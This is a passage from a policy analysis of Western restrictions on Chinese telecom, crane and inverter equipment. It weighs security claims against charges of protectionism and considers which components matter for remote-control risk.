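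These measures were a response to a broad trade dispute, so only part of their cost can be attributed to the crane duty. Sweden's experience is closer to a test of what happens when a government excludes a supplier. The Swedish telecoms regulator banned Huawei from 5G networks in October 2020. The share of a large Chinese 5G contract won by Ericsson, Huawei's Swedish competitor, then fell from about 11% in 2020 to about 2% in 2021, even though Ericsson had argued against the ban.

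Chinese retaliation can fall on companies that had no part in the decision to restrict Chinese equipment. A country that exports heavily to China may lose more in sales than it spends on new equipment. China can also restrict exports of the parts that replacement equipment needs. A European inverter factory that depends on Chinese electronics, for example, could face shortages just as its orders increase. Limits on remote access, such as Lithuania's, still let Chinese companies sell the hardware, so they give Beijing less to object to, but they may not prevent retaliation entirely.

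### Whether this is protectionism

Chinese officials and companies often call these rules protectionism in the name of security, and parts of the American system support that charge. The FCC's ban covers inverters from allied countries, so one made in Germany by a German company would be barred, while one made in a Chinese-owned factory in the United States might be allowed if enough of its components were domestic. Applicants for an exemption have to promise to manufacture in the United States rather than prove that their product is safe. The rail funding rule uses trade criteria, and the 100% crane duty came from an investigation into China's industrial dominance. In Europe, some of the loudest calls for restrictions come from manufacturers that compete with Chinese companies.

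Defenders of these rules can answer that dependence on a foreign supplier is a security problem even if its products contain no backdoors. The FCC cited supply disruption as one of two reasons for its ban, and domestic factories directly address that risk. Europe's subsidy case against Nuctech raises a similar concern. A policy can also benefit local manufacturers without being designed to.

That answer justifies helping domestic or allied manufacturers, but not refusing to consider evidence about security. A rule meant to stop remote shutdowns should allow equipment when there is proof that the supplier can no longer send it commands, and should treat a German factory differently from one under Beijing's control. Lithuania's law passes this test fairly well, while the FCC's listing mostly fails it. Lithuania has no large inverter manufacturer to protect, and owners there can keep Chinese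 equipment once the connection is closed.

### Chinese parts in other countries' products

A crane or inverter with a European or American brand may still contain Chinese components. The FCC's rule measures domestic content by cost, which is a poor guide to security. In an inverter with $1,000 worth of components, a $20 mobile module is only 2% of the component cost, but it may be the only part that can receive outside commands. The manufacturer could meet the 65% requirement with American metalwork and circuit boards and still buy that module in China. The tax-credit route is stricter because it excludes inverters made with material assistance from certain foreign entities.

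Law360's *FCC Wants To Extend Covered List's Reach To Components* reports that the FCC has announced plans to extend its list from finished products to the parts inside them. This would close part of the gap, but costs would rise quickly if the list covered ordinary screws and capacitors as well as radios and processors. Software is harder to trace than hardware because a program may be written in several countries and run on servers in another. Walton (2026), in *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid*, reports that grid equipment manufacturers have asked for clearer rules because the origin of digital products can be difficult to determine.

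Buyers can make this manageable by focusing on the few parts that matter for security: the radio or modem, the main processor and its firmware, the signing key, and the cloud service. If a port buys a Finnish crane made with Chinese steel, the steel poses little risk, but the port should still find out who made the modem and who can log in to the crane's systems.
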